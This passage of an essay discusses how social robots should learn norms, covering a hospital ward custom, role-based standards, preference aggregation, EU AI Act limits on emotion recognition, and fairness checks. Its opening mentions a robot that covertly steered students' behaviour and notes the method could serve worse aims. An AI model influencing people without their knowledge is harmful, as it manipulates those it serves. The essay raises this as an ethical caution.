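Hitron and colleagues suggest that designers could use counter-biased robots to reduce stereotypes, but they also see the danger. People normally announce affirmative action, whereas these students didn't know that the robot was influencing them. Someone with worse aims could use the same method. A teacher could more honestly tell the class that the robot gives the next turn to whoever has spoken least. This may help girls if boys have been doing most of the talking, and it helps quiet boys too. However, it might do less to change stereotypes than a robot that always favours girls.

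### The conventions of the ward

If a robot may strengthen or weaken a ward's custom of answering relatives instead of the patient, somebody has to decide which it should do. One answer is to leave it to the community's conventions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through an established pattern of approval and disapproval. The ward's custom is a convention if staff keep it up because they have always done so. It's also a norm if they frown at a nurse who talks to the patient instead.

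There is a good case for following conventions. Leibo and colleagues argue that people in a society disagree about basic values but live together because norms and institutions settle their conflicts. They say a single standard for all AI systems would either impose one group's values on the rest or be so bland that it suited nobody. They would prefer many different systems that communities could adapt to their own use. On a ward with patients from many countries, some families expect a son to speak for his mother, and an outsider's rule could offend them.

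They also think current AI models make this approach practical. Researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. They argue that one can now tell the robot to behave as a human janitor would. But if someone told the hospital robot to behave like a nurse on this ward, it would answer the son.

Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriate behaviour isn't always morally good, and give the example of slavery, which people once considered appropriate. They care most about whether a community has healthy ways to resolve conflicts, which should also keep the losing side engaged. So the hospital would need a way for patients to challenge the custom.

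A complaints form probably isn't enough. A patient who stays four days and depends on the nurses for pain relief is unlikely to show much disapproval. Her son can complain without risking his own care, but he has no reason to complain about getting answers. A ward's conventions will therefore tend to suit the people who can object safely.

### A standard for the robot's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on them. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, they want standards that developers can justify to each person on grounds that "none can reasonably reject".

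This test gives patients much more weight. The mother can reasonably reject a rule that always leaves her out of conversations about her own body. Her son would have no reasonable objection to the robot speaking to her first, since he can still hear the answer or ask her for it. Saving a minute is a weak reason for ignoring her, though the staff may say that he understands faster. All three could accept a standard where the robot answers whoever asked, if it is allowed to tell them, and includes relatives when the patient wants that.

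How the hospital reaches this agreement can change the result. If 12 nurses, ten relatives and six patients vote, the nurses and relatives could carry the custom by 22 to six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a rule affects most, who often know most about its effects, or giving people a veto when a rule affects one of their rights. If patients had a veto over who hears about their care, the custom would fail.

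They also discuss what to do if people can't agree:

- The designers can ask what everyone would agree to if they did negotiate.
- If a choice hardly affects others, each person can have a system with their own settings.
- If it can seriously harm others, people still have strong reasons to settle at least on minimum safety standards.

The first option is easy but risky, because a manager who imagines what patients would accept may imagine patients who agree with her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which takes up this role-based approach, calls for fair deliberation among the people concerned, not just imagined agreement, and for communities with different ideas of a good life to truly author the models that serve them. Very ill patients can't attend many meetings, so a hospital would also have to consult former patients and visit current ones at the bedside.

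The second option works well here. If one patient chooses to let her son speak for her, the robot can still speak to the woman in the next bed.

### What the user wants

The third answer is that a robot should do what its user prefers, but on the ward it isn't clear who the user is. The nurse sent the robot, the patient is waiting for it, and her son may be the one talking to it.

One could try to satisfy all of them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this under certain assumptions. Suppose each person's preferences fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the AI system's preferences do too. If the system must also prefer whatever everyone prefers, its utility has to be a weighted sum:

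U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Suppose the patient gains 3 points if the robot answers her, and the other two gain nothing. If the robot answers the son, he gains 2 points, the nurse gains 2 because the son deals with the follow-up questions, and the patient gains nothing. With equal weights, answering the son wins 4 to 3. If the patient's preference counts double, answering her wins 6 to 4. The theorem doesn't set the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial person should imagine being equally likely to be anyone involved.

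Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one can compare people's gains on a single scale like this. They also object that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, which is a problem even if the patient is the only user. A woman whom doctors have talked past for 20 years may say that she doesn't mind, and a robot that simply took her word for it would talk past her too. They conclude that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but shouldn't be the standard itself.

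They point out that much AI training already works this way. When developers ask people to compare two answers, they usually ask which is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the person would enjoy. The ratings therefore teach the model a standard for how an assistant should behave, although developers often call them preferences.

The three accounts agree in some cases and not in others:

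| The patient... | Ward's conventions | Standard for the role | Patient's stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| is alert and wants to hear for herself | The robot answers her son | It answers her | It answers her |
| has asked her son to deal with the staff | It answers her son | It answers her son, and her too if she asks | It answers her son |
| has given up asking | It answers her son | It speaks to her first and asks what she wants | It probably leaves her out |
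| is too confused to follow the answer | It answers her son | It tells her what she can follow, and refers him to a nurse | Unclear |

The standard for the role does best overall, mainly because of the third row, but the robot still needs the other two accounts. It needs the ward's conventions to know how loudly to speak or whether to use her first name, and her preferences to know whether she wants her son involved.

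The hospital should set the standard together with patients, relatives and staff, and the ward should fill in the details. The robot shouldn't decide by itself that a custom is unjust, since it may have misunderstood what it saw. If the staff keep telling it to answer relatives, it can keep to the hospital's standard and report the disagreement to whoever maintains its norms.

### What the law forbids in one setting and allows in another

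Some customs are illegal, so local agreement cannot justify following them. In many countries, an adult patient who can make her own decisions has a right to hear about her treatment, and staff generally need her permission before they discuss it with her son. Parents usually hold these rights for their child, so the law may expect a school to give a mother the kind of information about her child that a hospital would have to keep from a patient's adult son.

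Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act depends on the setting even more directly. As quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, it prohibits marketing or using AI systems to infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The law presumably singles out these two settings because employees and pupils can seldom refuse when an employer or school wants to watch them.

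The European Commission's guidelines explain what counts as inferring an emotion. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, a system may detect that someone is smiling, but not conclude that she is happy. According to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the ban also does not cover detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue, or inferring emotions from written text without biometric data such as a person's face or voice.

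If Gwen, the robot in Serholt and colleagues' story, inferred from a pupil's face and voice that she was frustrated, a school in the EU probably couldn't use it. The robot could still notice that she had got four answers wrong, or respond if she typed "I hate this". CMS lists emotion detection in an online language course as allowed, so she might meet similar software at home. A school might argue that a robot looking for frightened faces serves safety because it could reveal abuse, but the school would need legal advice before relying on that argument.

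The ban probably doesn't stop a robot from inferring that a hospital patient is afraid, because the hospital is a workplace for its staff but not for her. According to CMS's summary, a call centre may track its customers' emotions, and a patient seems to be in a similar position. If a court disagreed, the hospital could rely on the medical exception, but only if it had a medical reason. A companion robot that read her face to choose a television programme wouldn't qualify. The ban doesn't cover detecting that she is in pain in any case.

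The same robot is not allowed to infer that the nurse beside the bed is angry. The law firm Wiggin gives a very similar example of a prohibited system, one that infers that an employee is unhappy or angry with a customer. If the robot's camera captures both women, its software would need to analyse only the patient's face. If the software can't reliably tell them apart, the hospital should switch off emotion recognition. SafeDQN, the navigation system for emergency departments, is probably allowed, because it measures how many staff are around a patient and how fast they move, not how they feel.

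The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover ordinary family life. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act doesn't prohibit all emotion recognition. A robot like UBTech's U1 could therefore estimate a wife's mood at home without violating the ban, though privacy law may still limit what happens to the record. The ban may apply to a paid carer, because the home is her workplace. It would probably protect her if the agency that employs her supplied the robot. Her protection is less certain if the family bought it, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

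A hospital or school can't leave all this to the manufacturer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25* explains that the ban applies to organisations that use a system as well as companies that provide it, and that each case needs its own assessment. BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same article notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The guidelines date from 2025, so anyone relying on them should also check the Act for later amendments.

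The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to infer sensitive characteristics such as race, and that ban applies beyond work and school. A robot that stays within the law can still behave badly. The wife, for example, may have good reasons to object to a record of her moods even where keeping one is legal.

### Fairness as a test of norms

Fairness principles couldn't determine a robot's next action, but they are more useful for checking a norm proposed for teaching to the robot, because checking only requires finding out whether something is wrong with the norm.

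Whether the custom passes depends on which patients are compared. It seems to pass if staff answer the relatives of every patient who has visitors, but it may not if they do so mostly with older patients. Suppose a hospital samples 100 conversations with relatives present, 50 involving patients over 80 and 50 involving patients under 50. It finds that staff spoke to the relatives instead of the patient in 45 conversations in the older group and ten in the younger. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as older patients asking their children to speak for them more often. If it doesn't, the staff are treating people worse because of their age, and the robot shouldn't copy them.

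The custom also looks unfair because the patient loses control over her own care while her son and the nurse save time. Nobody asked her, so the procedure is flawed even if every patient gets the same treatment.

A norm that seems generous can hide this kind of imbalance. Leibo and colleagues cite research by Babcock and co-workers on necessary tasks that bring little reward. Women volunteered for these tasks more often than men, received more requests to do them and agreed more often. Everyone involved may have thought it appropriate to help. A classroom robot that asked for volunteers to tidy up could likewise end up with the same few girls putting the chairs away every day. To avoid this, the robot could keep count of who has helped and ask somebody else.

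People can still disagree about whether a norm is fair. Leibo and colleagues note that two people sharing a cake might cut it down the middle, let one cut and the other choose, or give more to whoever deserves it. Unequal treatment isn't always a reason to reject a norm. The Korean family in *LUDIUS* serves elders before children, but the children lose very little by waiting and can expect to be served first when they are old. The patient on the ward gets nothing comparable in return for being ignored. The hospital therefore has good reason to let a robot follow the family's custom at a holiday meal and to keep it from learning the ward's.
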